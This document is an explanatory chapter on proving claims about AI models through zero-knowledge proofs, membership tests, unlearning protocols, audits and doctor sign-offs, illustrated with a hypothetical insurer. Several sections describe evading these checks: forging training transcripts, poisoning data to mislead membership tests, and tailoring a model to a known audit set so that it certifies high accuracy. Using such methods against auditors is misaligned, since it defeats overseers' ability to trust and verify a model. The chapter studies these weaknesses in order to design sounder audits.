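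A sorted tree can't detect paraphrases, because the hashes of a message and its paraphrase are unrelated. The insurer has to compare every message with every record, which means ten billion comparisons for 10,000 messages and a million records. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, a possible framework for this. The insurer would commit to its data and weights and prove that the data produced the weights. Auditors could then ask the insurer to prove the result of a calculation on the hidden data, such as the smallest distance between any record and any patient message.

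The parties still have to agree on d and the radius r. Many patients with chest pain write much the same thing, so a large radius would flag records unrelated to this patient, while a small one would miss the clerk's note. No radius would catch a summary such as "12% of patients complained about delays", because it draws on thousands of messages without resembling any of them.

I think the insurer would do better to prove where each record came from. If every training record carries a signature from an approved source, such as the claims database, and the messaging system isn't an approved source, nobody has to search the records for paraphrased messages. The patient then has to trust whoever signs the records, since a clerk could still copy a message into a claims file.

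### Base models and other models' outputs

A proof of fine-tuning does not show what data the base model was trained on. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* only publishes a hash of the starting weights to identify that model. Liu and Sharma also make no claim about the starting weights. They assume that a verifier who has those weights would notice anything hidden in them, which is optimistic because nobody can determine a model's training set from its weights.

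Sometimes a date is enough to prove that data was left out of training. If a public log shows that the base model's weights existed in 2024, they can't have been trained on a message that the patient wrote in 2025. An insurer that picks a base model older than the messages it holds therefore needs no proof from the model's maker.

Exclusion is harder to prove when the training data includes text written by other models. Suppose the insurer trained a customer service chatbot on patient messages. It asks the chatbot to invent 50,000 realistic cases and trains version 4.2 on them. The dataset contains no patient messages and every proof about it is correct, but version 4.2 has still learned from the messages. To rule this out, the insurer has to label all machine-written text and prove the same exclusion claim for each model that wrote any of it. Those models may have learned from other models,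 so the insurer has to repeat the process until it reaches models that are older than the messages or that learned entirely from documented human text.

### Why a negative test proves little

Outsiders rarely get any of these proofs. Shen and colleagues found that no current policy requires developers to let people ask whether a particular text was in the training data. California's AB 2013 requires only a public summary of that data, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A developer that admits to using someone's data may face a far more expensive lawsuit, so it could rationally choose to break the disclosure rule.

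Membership inference tests a finished model, trying to tell from its behaviour whether it trained on a given text. Models usually assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on, so the test checks whether the model gives the text an unusually high probability.

Early tests seemed to work well, but their benchmarks compared older texts from the training data with newer texts from outside it, so the tests were mostly detecting changes in language over time. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tests did no better than guessing when researchers removed this difference. Newer tests combine weak evidence from hundreds of documents. Shetty and colleagues tried one of these on five datasets that a model had trained on, and it detected only two.

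If this test's true detection rate were 40% and its false alarm rate were 5%, a negative result would be weak evidence that the insurer hadn't used the messages. Someone who had put the chance that the insurer used them at 50% should lower it only to about 39%.

Better statistics don't change this, because the tests limit false accusations rather than misses. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares each suspect text with texts the model definitely hasn't seen, and guarantees a limit on the share of identified texts that are wrong. On one benchmark, with the limit set at 5%, 4.94% of the identified texts were wrong. This guarantee is useful to an author who wants to sue, but it doesn't cover the training texts the method fails to identify. In another test, with the limit set at 50%, the method still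 missed 14% of the texts the model had trained on.

Other people can also interfere with the evidence. Mangaokar and colleagues showed that someone who can plant text in a model's training data can make membership tests wrongly indicate that data was included or that it was left out.

### PRISM, a test for absence

Shetty and colleagues at JPMorgan designed a test called PRISM to provide positive evidence that a model did not train on a dataset. It relies on the fact that ranking documents by how hard they are to predict tends to give a similar order for different language models. If one model trains on the documents, its order changes, because the hardest documents become much easier for it to predict.

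For each document, PRISM looks at the tokens that the model found most surprising. It scores each of them as

z = (log p − μ) / σ,

where p is the probability the model gave the token, and μ and σ are the average and spread of log p over all the tokens the model could have chosen. The document's score is the average z, and the scores put the documents in order. A rank correlation then measures how well two models agree, from 1 for the same order to 0 for no relation.

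The researchers first compared two open models, Pythia-410m and Pythia-1b, on Wikipedia text that neither had seen, and the correlation between them was 0.84. After they trained Pythia-410m further on six billion tokens that included this text, the correlation fell to 0.25. The text from each source was a tiny part of the extra training. For example, 500 texts from PubMed medical articles made up about 0.003% of the tokens, but the correlation on them still fell from 0.84 to 0.33.

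An auditor who tests version 4.2 has no earlier copy of it to compare with. PRISM therefore uses a reference model that has definitely not seen the messages, and makes a second copy of it. The auditor trains this copy on the messages and at the same time trains it to imitate version 4.2's token probabilities. The copy is a rough guess at how version 4.2 would behave if it had seen the messages. The test statistic is

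Δ = ρ(reference, target) − ρ(trained copy, target),

where ρ is the rank correlation and the target is the model under test. For the PubMed articles, Δ was 0.84 − 0.42 = 0.42 when the target had not seen them and 0.33 − 0.59 = −0.26 when it had.

To allow for chance, PRISM draws 10,000 random resamples of the documents and recalculates Δ for each. If fewer than 5% of the resamples give a Δ of zero or less, the auditor concludes that the target did not train on the dataset.

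| Target model | Tests | Times PRISM ruled out training |
|---|---|---|
| Four models that had not seen the data | 32 | 32 (all correct) |
| A model trained on half of each dataset, tested on the other half | 8 | 7 (all correct) |
| The same model, tested on the half it had seen | 8 | 0 |
| The same model and half, with a much smaller reference model | 8 | 6 (all wrong) |

The last row is worrying because PRISM wrongly cleared the target on three of four datasets, both with reference models of 70 million weights and with those of 160 million. The third row is also less reassuring than it looks. In five of its eight tests, Δ was above zero, which is the wrong direction, and PRISM avoided a mistake only because the result could have been chance. For the arXiv papers, the two correlations were 0.447 and 0.393. If they had stayed the same with four times as many papers, PRISM would have cleared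 a model that had trained on those papers.

The result also depends on how strongly the copy imitates the target. The researchers chose that strength with the help of one model that had seen the data and one that hadn't, but an auditor of version 4.2 doesn't have two such models. They found that weaker imitation risked clearing a model that had in fact trained on the data.

PRISM needs the target's token probabilities, which many services don't reveal. A clean reference model is easy to find for private messages, since any model older than the messages will do. But the auditor needs the messages and must train another model on them, which patients may not welcome. The results become unstable with fewer than about 150 documents, so one patient can't test her own few messages. Shetty and colleagues also say that PRISM assumes the model was trained on all of a dataset or none of it. If the insurer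 used a tenth of the messages, the test's result isn't reliable.

### When two datasets give the same weights

In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argued that no test of a model's weights can prove that certain data was left out of training, because the same weights could have come from a dataset that included the data or from one that didn't.

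Different training examples can change a model's weights in the same way. In the one-weight model from the previous section, an input of 3 with a right answer of 5 gave a slope of 6 and moved the weight from 2 to 1.94. Starting from the same weight of 2, an input of 2 with a right answer of 2.5 leads the model to predict 4. The slope is 2 × (4 − 2.5) × 2 = 6, and the weight again moves to 1.94, so nobody can tell from the new weight which example the model saw.

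A real model has millions of weights, and a different example would have to move all of them in nearly the same way. But each training step uses the average over a batch of examples, and many different batches can have almost the same average. Thudi and colleagues proved that large enough batches from two similar datasets will almost certainly allow a match within any chosen tolerance.

This undermines training transcripts too. Someone who has the complete transcript of a run could replace the batches that contained the messages, so a transcript that passes a replay within some tolerance doesn't prove the messages were absent. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim a trainer can make is that it ran a particular procedure under outside scrutiny.

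In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how serious the problem is. They trained four small networks, the largest with 5.7 million weights, and compared the error that remains after such a replacement with the rounding noise in an honest replay.

Replacing a whole batch produced an error at least 10,000 times the largest noise from honest training at 32-bit precision. A verifier who knew the normal noise level would notice it easily. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, the error was still about 100 times the noise, but replacing just one example in a batch of 100 sometimes produced an error no larger than the noise. A few patient messages scattered through a large dataset would be much like that single example. The insurer would still have to escape detection every time a message came up in training,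 and the size of the error varied widely during a run.

As with replayed answers, a tolerance that allows for different hardware gives a dishonest insurer more room to cheat. In one case, replays on the same type of GPU differed by about 10<sup>−8</sup>, while honest replays on a different type differed by up to 10<sup>−6</sup>.

The best answer is again to require replays to match exactly. Suliman and colleagues' replays did so when they used the same hardware and software and switched off automatic tuning. They also proved that for simple, fully connected networks trained on one example at a time, no other example gives exactly the same training step. With larger batches, exact replacements can exist, but they tend to contain impossible data, such as images with invalid pixel values. The researchers conjecture that finding valid replacements is infeasible, but nobody has proved this. They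 did not test large language models.

Thudi and colleagues are right that weights alone can't prove that data was left out of training, but their objection to transcripts is much weaker if the verifier demands exact results. The insurer can also make forgery harder by publishing a commitment to its dataset before training. It can't change the dataset afterwards, and the replacement data needed to forge a transcript depends on intermediate weights that don't exist when it commits. A proof that tolerates approximation, as in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, needs a separate argument that its tolerance is too small to exploit.

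### Proving that data was deleted later

Suppose the insurer admits that it trained version 4.2 on the messages, and the patient demands that it remove them. European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased. Machine unlearning is the attempt to extend that right to models.

The straightforward method is to retrain the model without the messages. This is expensive, so some developers divide the data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine the models' outputs. If the patient's messages are all in one of ten equal parts, the insurer has to repeat only about a tenth of the training.

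Approximate unlearning takes even less computation. The developer adjusts the existing weights and then argues that they are close to what retraining would have produced. Thudi and colleagues' objection applies fully here. If a dataset without the messages could have produced the existing weights, the insurer could meet the definition of unlearning without changing version 4.2. Closeness to a retrained model is therefore not evidence of deletion. The insurer has to prove that it carried out a procedure that removes the messages. If that procedure is retraining, it needs the same exclusion proof as before, this time for the new model version.

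*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) turns this into a protocol. In each round, the model's owner commits to the current dataset and proves that it trained the model correctly after adding or removing records. The owner also keeps a list of hashes of deleted records, and the patient receives a proof that her record is on it. The protocol's definition of security counts deleting a record and later putting it back as cheating, which a single proof of deletion wouldn't reveal. Liu and Sharma place this work among methods that so far handle only tiny models.

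A proof of deletion covers only one model. The insurer may have kept a copy of version 4.2 or trained other models on its outputs, and those models would still carry traces of the messages. Shen and colleagues add that removing information from a model doesn't guarantee any change in what it produces, so the new version might still write something very close to the patient's message. The patient also needs evidence that the insurer has stopped using the old version, and that evidence has to come from the logs and version checks described earlier.

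## Proving that a hidden model passed an audit

The insurer's second claim is that version 4.2 passed an audit. If the insurer hands the model over, an auditor can test it and sign the result together with the model's hash. If it refuses, she can still test the model through zero-knowledge proofs. The statement to prove extends the one for a single answer:

the insurer knows weights θ such that A is a commitment to θ, and the model f<sub>θ</sub> gets the result v on the test cases S.

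The insurer proves the model's answer to each case in S, then proves that it calculated v correctly from those answers. The result v can be an accuracy, a difference between two groups of patients or anything else a program can calculate.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) shows how flexible this is with ZkAudit, the framework mentioned earlier for proving calculations on committed data and weights. Checking that a copyright holder's picture resembled none of about 1,000 training images cost $108. Testing how a film recommender would have behaved with different inputs or settings cost $8,456, because the provider had to prove the training twice. The models were small. ZkAudit also reveals their architecture and doesn't protect against manipulated training data.

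### A fairness gap on forty claims

Demographic parity is a common measure of fairness between groups. It compares how often the model decides in favour of each group:

gap = |share of women's claims paid − share of men's claims paid|.

Suppose the auditor tests version 4.2 on 40 claims, 20 from women and 20 from men. The model pays 12 of the women's claims and 15 of the men's. The shares paid are 0.60 and 0.75, so the gap is 0.15. If the audit allows a gap of at most 0.10, the model fails.

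*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes how to prove that such a gap is within a limit without revealing the individual decisions. The insurer keeps hidden counts of claims made and claims paid, separately for women and men. For each test case, it proves the model's decision and updates the counts, and at the end it proves that the gap is within the limit. Because division is awkward in the arithmetic these proofs use, the insurer can multiply instead. Here |12 × 20 − 15 × 20| is 60, and a limit of 0.10 allows at most 0.10 × 20 × 20 = 40, so no valid proof exists.

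### Commit first, then choose the test

Such a proof covers only the cases in S. If the insurer knows those cases before it commits to a model, it can tailor a model to them, and the proof will still be correct. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found that a provider who knows the audit set in advance can certify over 99% accuracy on it with a model that gets under 30% of fresh cases right. It also found that six of nine published schemes were at least partly vulnerable to this.

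The cryptography in those schemes works as intended, since the committed model does get the certified score. The weakness is in what the schemes guarantee. Three of the six are vulnerable if the audit uses public test data, an option their designers suggest.

Luck and colleagues propose a stricter definition of security. A model should pass if it has the required property on the whole population of cases, and fail if it doesn't, apart from a small error that the auditor can calculate. Their protocol achieves this with three steps in a fixed order:

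1. The provider commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws test cases at random from the population and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves that the committed model meets the pass mark on those cases.

The second step makes the cases independent of the model, so ordinary statistics apply. Let t be the error rate the auditor is willing to accept, n the number of cases and δ a margin for chance. The model passes if its measured error is at most t + δ. A model with a true error of t or less then passes, and one with a true error above t + 2δ fails, each except with probability at most

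2e<sup>−2nδ²</sup>.

With 10,000 cases and a margin of 0.02, this is about 0.07%. If the auditor accepts a 5% error rate, the pass mark is 7%, and the certificate shows that the true error is at most 9%. An auditor who needs to show that the true error is at most 5% must set the pass mark at 3%, and will fail some models whose true error is below 5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

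Fairness gaps need larger samples because each group's share has its own error. In Luck and colleagues' version, a model passes if its measured gap is at most t + 2δ, where t is the target and δ is the margin. Passing guarantees a true gap of at most t + 4δ, and the relevant sample size is that of the smaller group. With 10,000 claims from that group, a margin of 2 percentage points and a target of 5, the certificate guarantees only that the gap is at most 13 points. These formulas are cautious. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used the same kind of bound to choose a sample accurate to within 5%, the actual error was 1.1%.

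The auditor also needs a source of cases that the insurer hasn't seen. She can't use past claims, because the insurer has them all. She could use claims that arrive after the commitment and have independent doctors decide which treatments were necessary.

An earlier scheme by Kang and colleagues, one of the three that Luck and colleagues found unexposed, follows the right order of events and also requires deposits. The provider commits to its model and the customer to a test set, and both pay a deposit. The customer then reveals the test set. If the provider can't prove the accuracy it claimed, it loses its deposit. Otherwise, the customer pays for the service.

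### zkLLMPoT step by step

*zkLLMPoT*, published in October 2026, applies the same order to large language models. In the insurer's case it would work like this:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure and which results are acceptable. The insurer turns the model's architecture and this measure into a fixed set of equations.
2. The insurer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the insurer.
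4. The insurer runs the model on them, and commits to the result and to the intermediate values in every layer.
5. Working back from the result, it proves that each layer's output follows from its input and the committed weights.
6. The auditor checks each of these proofs, and checks that they join up without a gap.
7. She checks the values the proofs rely on against the commitments and the test texts.
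8. She accepts if every check succeeds and the result is in the acceptable range.

After the second step, the insurer can no longer change the weights, the architecture, the measure or the pass mark. Only the texts remain to be chosen, and the auditor chooses them.

The standard measure is the model's error in predicting the next token of a text. The auditor can instead measure the difference in error between two sets of texts as a test of fairness, the error on a single text as a sign of memorisation, or the error on examples of refusing harmful requests. The fairness test compares prediction errors rather than shares of claims paid, so it doesn't measure demographic parity.

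The system proves only that the finished weights achieve a certain result, although its name stands for "proof of training". The computation required therefore doesn't depend on how long the model was trained, but the proof can't support the insurer's third claim.

Proving took 41 to 59 seconds on one A100 GPU for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The auditor's checks took less than half a second. Committing to the weights of the smaller models took another two to three and a half minutes, but the insurer does this only once per version of its model.

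These times are sums of separate measurements for the main operations, not the time for one complete proof. The researchers used artificial numbers in tables of the right size instead of real weights and texts, and estimated some of the figures from curves fitted to other measurements. Each test text was 512 tokens long. At that length, attention (the part of the model that relates every token to every other) already took more than half of the proving time. The work for attention grows with the square of the text's length, so a 20,000-token medical file, about 39 times longer, would require about 1,500 times as much of it.

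Proving a sample of 10,000 short cases at 131 seconds each would take one GPU 15 days. That is practical for a yearly audit, especially with several GPUs. The order of events doesn't depend on the proof system, so the insurer could use a faster one. At FlashProve's 110 tokens a second, 10,000 cases of 512 tokens would take about 13 hours, if it handles the tokens a model reads as fast as those it writes.

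Enclaves can also run such audits. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes using them for models that assess funding applications. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends enclaves when everyone trusts the hardware, and full zero-knowledge audits when the evidence must rest on cryptography alone and others may want to recheck it later.

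### Guarantees for every input in a region

A test score, even from a very large sample, is evidence about cases like those the auditor drew, and the model may still behave oddly on a particular case. For some properties, the insurer can give a mathematical proof that covers infinitely many inputs.

Local robustness is the best-studied example. A model is locally robust at a given input if every input within a stated distance gets the same decision. Suppose a tiny model scores claims as

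score = 0.5 × max(0, 2a − b) − 0.1,

where a and b are two measurements from the patient's file, and the insurer pays if the score is at least 0.5. The patient has a = 0.5 and b = 0.2. Consider every file within 0.1 of hers on both measurements, so that a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Then 2a − b lies between 0.5 and 1.1, and the score between 0.15 and 0.45. The model refuses every one of these claims. The patient learns that a small error in her measurements didn't cause the refusal, which no number of test cases could have shown her for certain.

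*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) proves such guarantees for hidden networks. Its system, PANDA, builds on CROWN, an existing method that encloses each value in the network between two straight-line functions of the input and carries these limits forward layer by layer. The insurer runs CROWN normally and proves only that the limits are valid.

The hard part is showing that a straight line stays above a curve at every point of an interval. For the S-shaped curves in some networks, Zhong and colleagues need to check only four points. The distance between the line and the curve is smallest either at an end of the interval or where the two have the same slope, and an S-shaped curve has a given slope at no more than two points.

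For a network with 2.9 million weights, a proof took just under four minutes on one processor core, or about five and a half minutes with S-shaped curves. Checking the proof took 10 to 14 seconds. A small model that sorts medical questions into high and low risk took 23 seconds. These timings come from versions of the building blocks that don't hide the weights, but Zhong and colleagues expect hiding them to multiply the times by only a small constant.

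PANDA's guarantee covers the integer version of the network, not the floating-point original, and the proof reveals the architecture. Zhong and colleagues measured the effect of rounding only by experiment, whereas a rival system, Azkaban, accounts for it mathematically. CROWN's bounds can be too loose to prove a true guarantee, so a missing proof doesn't show that a model is fragile. zkLLMPoT's four main test models are about 380 to 520 times the size of a network with 2.9 million weights.

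*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also keeps the patient's file secret. She and the insurer calculate the limits together, in 0.1 to 200 seconds, and neither sees the other's data. But the method assumes that both sides follow the protocol, and a patient who distrusts the insurer has no reason to believe it will.

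*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper limit on a model's fairness gap across a whole population, without running the model on any test cases. It calculates the limit from the hidden weights and two sets of public statistics: how far the groups' averages differ on each input, such as income, and how far individuals stray from their group's average. The proof took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million weights.

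The limit holds for any set of people who fit the statistics. Zhang and colleagues suggest using census figures, but people who claim for a particular treatment may be very different from the general population. The limit also applies only to average scores, not to decisions. If every woman scored 0.49 and every man 0.51, the averages would differ by only 0.02, but with a threshold of 0.5 the insurer would pay all the men and none of the women.

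### Tying later decisions to the certified model

The auditor signs the audit result together with the commitment A. For the certificate to help the patient, the insurer must also show that the model behind A scored her claim. It can do this directly with a zero-knowledge proof of that score against the same A. As before, this works only if the insurer makes its decisions with the same integer version of the model that the auditor certified.

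Proving every claim decision may require too much computation, so Franzese and colleagues leave the proof to a later audit. The patient, or the hospital on her behalf, signs the file and sends it to the insurer. The insurer returns its decision with a signature covering both the file and the decision. The patient's software then sends the auditor a hash of both. This exchange takes about a quarter of a second, and the auditor learns nothing about the patient from the hash. If the records later disagree, the signatures show who changed them.

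At the audit, the insurer proves the fairness gap over all the recorded decisions. It also proves, for a random sample, that the certified model made the decision and that the records match the patients' hashes. For a network with 42.5 million weights, the audit took 9.7 seconds per decision on average. The audit can show that the insurer used the certified model for the vast majority of claims, but it could miss a few exceptions.

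This second audit also protects against a badly chosen first test. In OATH, the insurer may supply the original test cases itself. If they don't resemble real claims, the gap over real decisions will reveal the mismatch. Franzese and colleagues assume that the insurer doesn't collude with patients or invent fake ones, because invented claims would distort the gap.

### The limits of a certificate

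A model can pass on one fairness measure and fail on another. Suppose that, among the 40 claims, independent doctors found the treatment necessary for 12 of the women and 15 of the men, and the model paid exactly those claims. The demographic parity gap is still 0.15. Equal opportunity, another common measure, compares only the people whose claims should have been paid. The model paid all of them in both groups, so this gap is zero. A certificate that the model is "fair" means little to the patient unless it states the measure and the limit.

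Accuracy has a similar problem, because someone has to decide what the right answers are. If the auditor takes them from the insurer's own past decisions, a high score shows only that the model refuses the same claims the insurer did.

The population can also change after the audit. Suppose the model pays 90% of small claims and 50% of large ones, for women and men alike. On the day of the audit, half of each group's claims are large, so the model pays 70% of claims in both groups. A year later, 80% of the women's claims are large but only 20% of the men's. The same model now pays 58% of the women's claims and 82% of the men's, a gap of 24 percentage points. The certificate is still genuine because the model's weights haven't changed. Repeated audits of live decisions, as in OATH, would catch this for demographic parity, which can be measured without knowing which decisions were correct.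 For accuracy or equal opportunity, doctors would have to review new cases each time.

Test cases lose their value once the insurer has seen them. In both zkLLMPoT and Luck and colleagues' protocol, the auditor sends the cases to the provider, so the auditor needs new ones for the next version of the model. Luck and colleagues think an audit is unlikely to be secure if it relies on known public data or reuses a test set that the provider has largely learned.

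Fresh cases don't fully solve the problem of repeated attempts. If a model that should fail has a 0.07% chance of passing by luck, an insurer that submits 100 such models has up to a 6.5% chance that at least one will pass. The auditor should therefore record every commitment she tests in a public log, including those that fail, so the patient can see how many attempts came before the certificate.

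## Proving that a person approved the decision

The insurer's fourth claim is that a licensed doctor approved the refusal. An audit certificate can't prove this, because it covers only the model. The evidence has to come from the doctor as a sign-off, which is her recorded approval of this particular decision.

### Building a sign-off

To prove that a doctor approved the refusal, the insurer has to add evidence to the digital signature showing who held the key, what her role was, what she saw and when she signed.

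WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, supplies some of this. The doctor's phone or security key creates a key pair and keeps the private key in its own hardware. A sign-off could then work like this:

1. The insurer's software puts the patient's file, the model version, its score and the proposed refusal into one document, shows it to the doctor and hashes it.
2. It hashes the result again with a fresh random number and sends this to her device as a challenge.
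3. The device asks for her fingerprint, face or PIN. WebAuthn calls this user verification.
4. The device signs the challenge, the website's address and a flag that records whether user verification succeeded.
5. A timestamping service signs a hash of the whole package with the date and time.

The fingerprint never leaves the device, so the verifier learns only that whoever held the device could unlock it. That could be a colleague who knows the PIN. Cloud accounts also copy many passkeys to the owner's other devices. The signed data includes a flag that shows whether a passkey can be copied this way, and an insurer that wants one key per doctor should accept only keys that can't be.

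Proving which document the doctor saw on the screen is harder, because the insurer wrote the software and could show her one document and hash another. For card payments, some browsers solve this by displaying the amount and the payee themselves and adding both to the signed data. A doctor would need something similar, such as an open-source program that displays exactly the file it hashes and gives her a copy.

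To prove the approver's role, the medical register signs a credential stating that this public key belongs to a licensed doctor, in a certain speciality, until a certain date. The register also has to publish which licences it has suspended. The trusted time matters partly because an approval that a doctor signed in March is still valid if she lost her licence in June.

German doctors already carry a credential of this kind, an electronic card from their medical chambers that can produce legally binding signatures. Doctors found it tiresome to type a PIN for every prescription, so one PIN entry can now unlock up to 250 signatures over 24 hours. This is sensible for prescriptions the doctor has just written herself, but for refusals written by a model, it would remove most of the evidence that she was present for each one.

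### Proving that some doctor signed

Doctors who deny treatment may have good reason to stay anonymous, since angry patients could threaten them. The patient needs to know that a licensed doctor signed the decision, but not necessarily which doctor.

David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced group signatures for this in 1991. A manager gives each member of a group her own signing key, and anyone can check any member's signature with a single public key. The signature doesn't reveal which member made it, but the manager can find out using a separate key. If the insurer were the manager, it could unmask a doctor who approved too many payments. The medical register is a better choice, because it can identify a doctor who deserves discipline.

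A zero-knowledge proof can do the same with ordinary signatures. The register puts all the doctors' public keys in a Merkle tree and publishes the root R. The insurer then proves:

it knows a key K, a valid signature by K on this record, and a path from K to R.

The proof hides the key, the signature and the path. Such proofs are fast enough for daily use. In *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (Frigo and shelat, 2024), proving a signature of the type most passkeys use took about 60 milliseconds, and proving a complete identity credential took 1.2 seconds on a phone.

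Full anonymity would hide something the patient would like to know, namely how many other refusals the same doctor signed. The register can fix this by giving each doctor a secret number and committing to it in her entry. Each sign-off then carries

tag = hash(secret number, month),

with a proof that the tag comes from the signer's own entry. All of one doctor's sign-offs in March have the same tag, so anyone can count them without learning her name. In April she gets a new one. If the insurer employs only four doctors, however, none of this gives them much cover.

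### Two approvals

Some decisions need two people to approve them. The EU AI Act, for instance, generally forbids acting on a match from remote biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The verifier can check named signatures for two different names, but if the signatures are anonymous, the tag can use the case number instead of the month, so that two different tags show that two different doctors signed.

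A second doctor's approval is stronger evidence when it is independent of the first. If each doctor wrongly approves 10% of bad refusals, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will approve only 1%. If the second doctor sees the first one's approval and copies it, the figure stays at 10%. The insurer can reduce copying by having both doctors publish commitments to their verdicts before either verdict is revealed. But the doctors could still talk to each other, and the same score may mislead them both.

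### Approving a rule in advance

An AI agent that shops for someone may pay while that person is asleep, which raises the question of how to prove the person approved the purchase. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, the industry association that promotes passkeys, argues that today's payment systems assume a human is at the checkout and offer little verifiable evidence of what the user intended.

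Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses signed mandates. In the original design, a user who is present signs a cart mandate, which fixes the exact items and the price. A user who will be absent signs an intent mandate, which sets conditions such as "running shoes, at most $120, before Friday". A separate payment mandate shows the bank or card network that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

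Google has since donated the protocol, as it announced in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. At the same time, it published version 0.2, which supports what the FIDO Alliance calls "Human Not Present" payments. In March 2026, Mastercard added a compatible system, Verifiable Intent, which according to PPC Land logs the actions that users have authorised. A FIDO Alliance working group is drafting rules to distinguish a user's actions from her agent's. Its chairs come from Google, OpenAI and CVS Health, which also owns a large health insurer.

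An intent mandate proves that the user agreed to the conditions for a purchase, but not that she saw the item bought. Insurers can approve refusals in the same way. A medical director might sign a rule that the insurer won't pay for a vitamin D test unless the patient has a previous diagnosis of deficiency, and a computer could then apply it to thousands of claims. The director would have approved the rule, but not the individual refusals. A sign-off therefore needs a field showing whether the person approved a rule or a specific decision, a distinction AP2 already makes for payments.

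### Sealed records of human control over weapons

The idea of proving human approval to a distrustful outsider is older than the current AI boom. In May 2013, Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, asked how a treaty could ban weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves while allowing remote-controlled ones. Inspecting the software would not help much. They considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon has no hidden autonomous mode, and a state could add one with an update. They proposed collecting evidence about each attack instead:

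- The operator and the commander each have a physical key, and the weapon can't be used without them.
- The control console records what the operator saw, the commands given, and video of the operator's hands on the controls.
- A device called a glass box, whose design is public, stores a hash of this record and the time of the command. The state keeps the record itself.
- The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fired.
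- Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes on regular visits.

If another state later alleges that a machine made the decision to attack, the accused state can reveal its record of that attack, and the inspectors can check the record against the hash they already hold. The record must show that the command came before the shot. Until the state reveals a record, the inspectors have only strings of meaningless characters, so the scheme gives away little military information.

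The second glass box ties the approval to the act, which the insurer's sign-off does not do. A shot with no earlier command from a registered console therefore stands out. The scheme can't cover a weapon the state never registered.

Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave the command, and claim only that the evidence would be hard to forge. Altmann argued for secure records again eleven years later in *Verification Is Possible* (2024). Gubrud and Altmann also want the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment, and to hold fire otherwise. Video of hands on controls can't prove that the commander met this standard. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2021), Roff and Moyes write that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it,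 without understanding the situation, does not exercise human control in any substantive sense.

### Signing 300,000 refusals

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PXDX at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. An algorithm compared each claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for each diagnosis. If the claim didn't match the list, the algorithm passed it to one of the company's doctors, who signed the denials electronically in batches. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

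One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Even if she had spent all of her roughly 320 working hours on them, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. One patient she turned down, himself a doctor, appealed twice, and after seven months an outside reviewer found that his $350 blood test had been medically necessary. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

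Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PXDX exists to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. A former executive who helped create the system told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

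Every one of those denials had a real doctor's signature. If Cigna had used the full sign-off described above, with security keys and credentials from the medical register, all 300,000 could still have passed the check. The timestamps would have been the most useful part, because an outsider could have seen how quickly the doctors signed without relying on a leak.

Quick signatures are hard to avoid because careful review takes so much time and money. At five minutes each, those 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months' work for 78 doctors. According to former executives, a properly reviewed denial can cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as the tests in question. Before PXDX, Cigna often paid such claims because that was cheaper than reviewing them.

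### Doctors who do look

A doctor who opens the file may still defer to the model, a tendency known as automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong.

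| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the very experienced group got most of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong.

Explanations don't seem to help people much in catching a model's errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave written cases to 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed 73% correctly on their own. Accuracy fell to 62% when they used a deliberately biased model, and was 64% when the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its answer, which should have exposed the bias.

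Training isn't a complete answer either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The doctors could consult a chatbot's advice on six cases. Those who got unaltered advice scored 85%, and those whose advice contained planted errors in three cases scored 73%.

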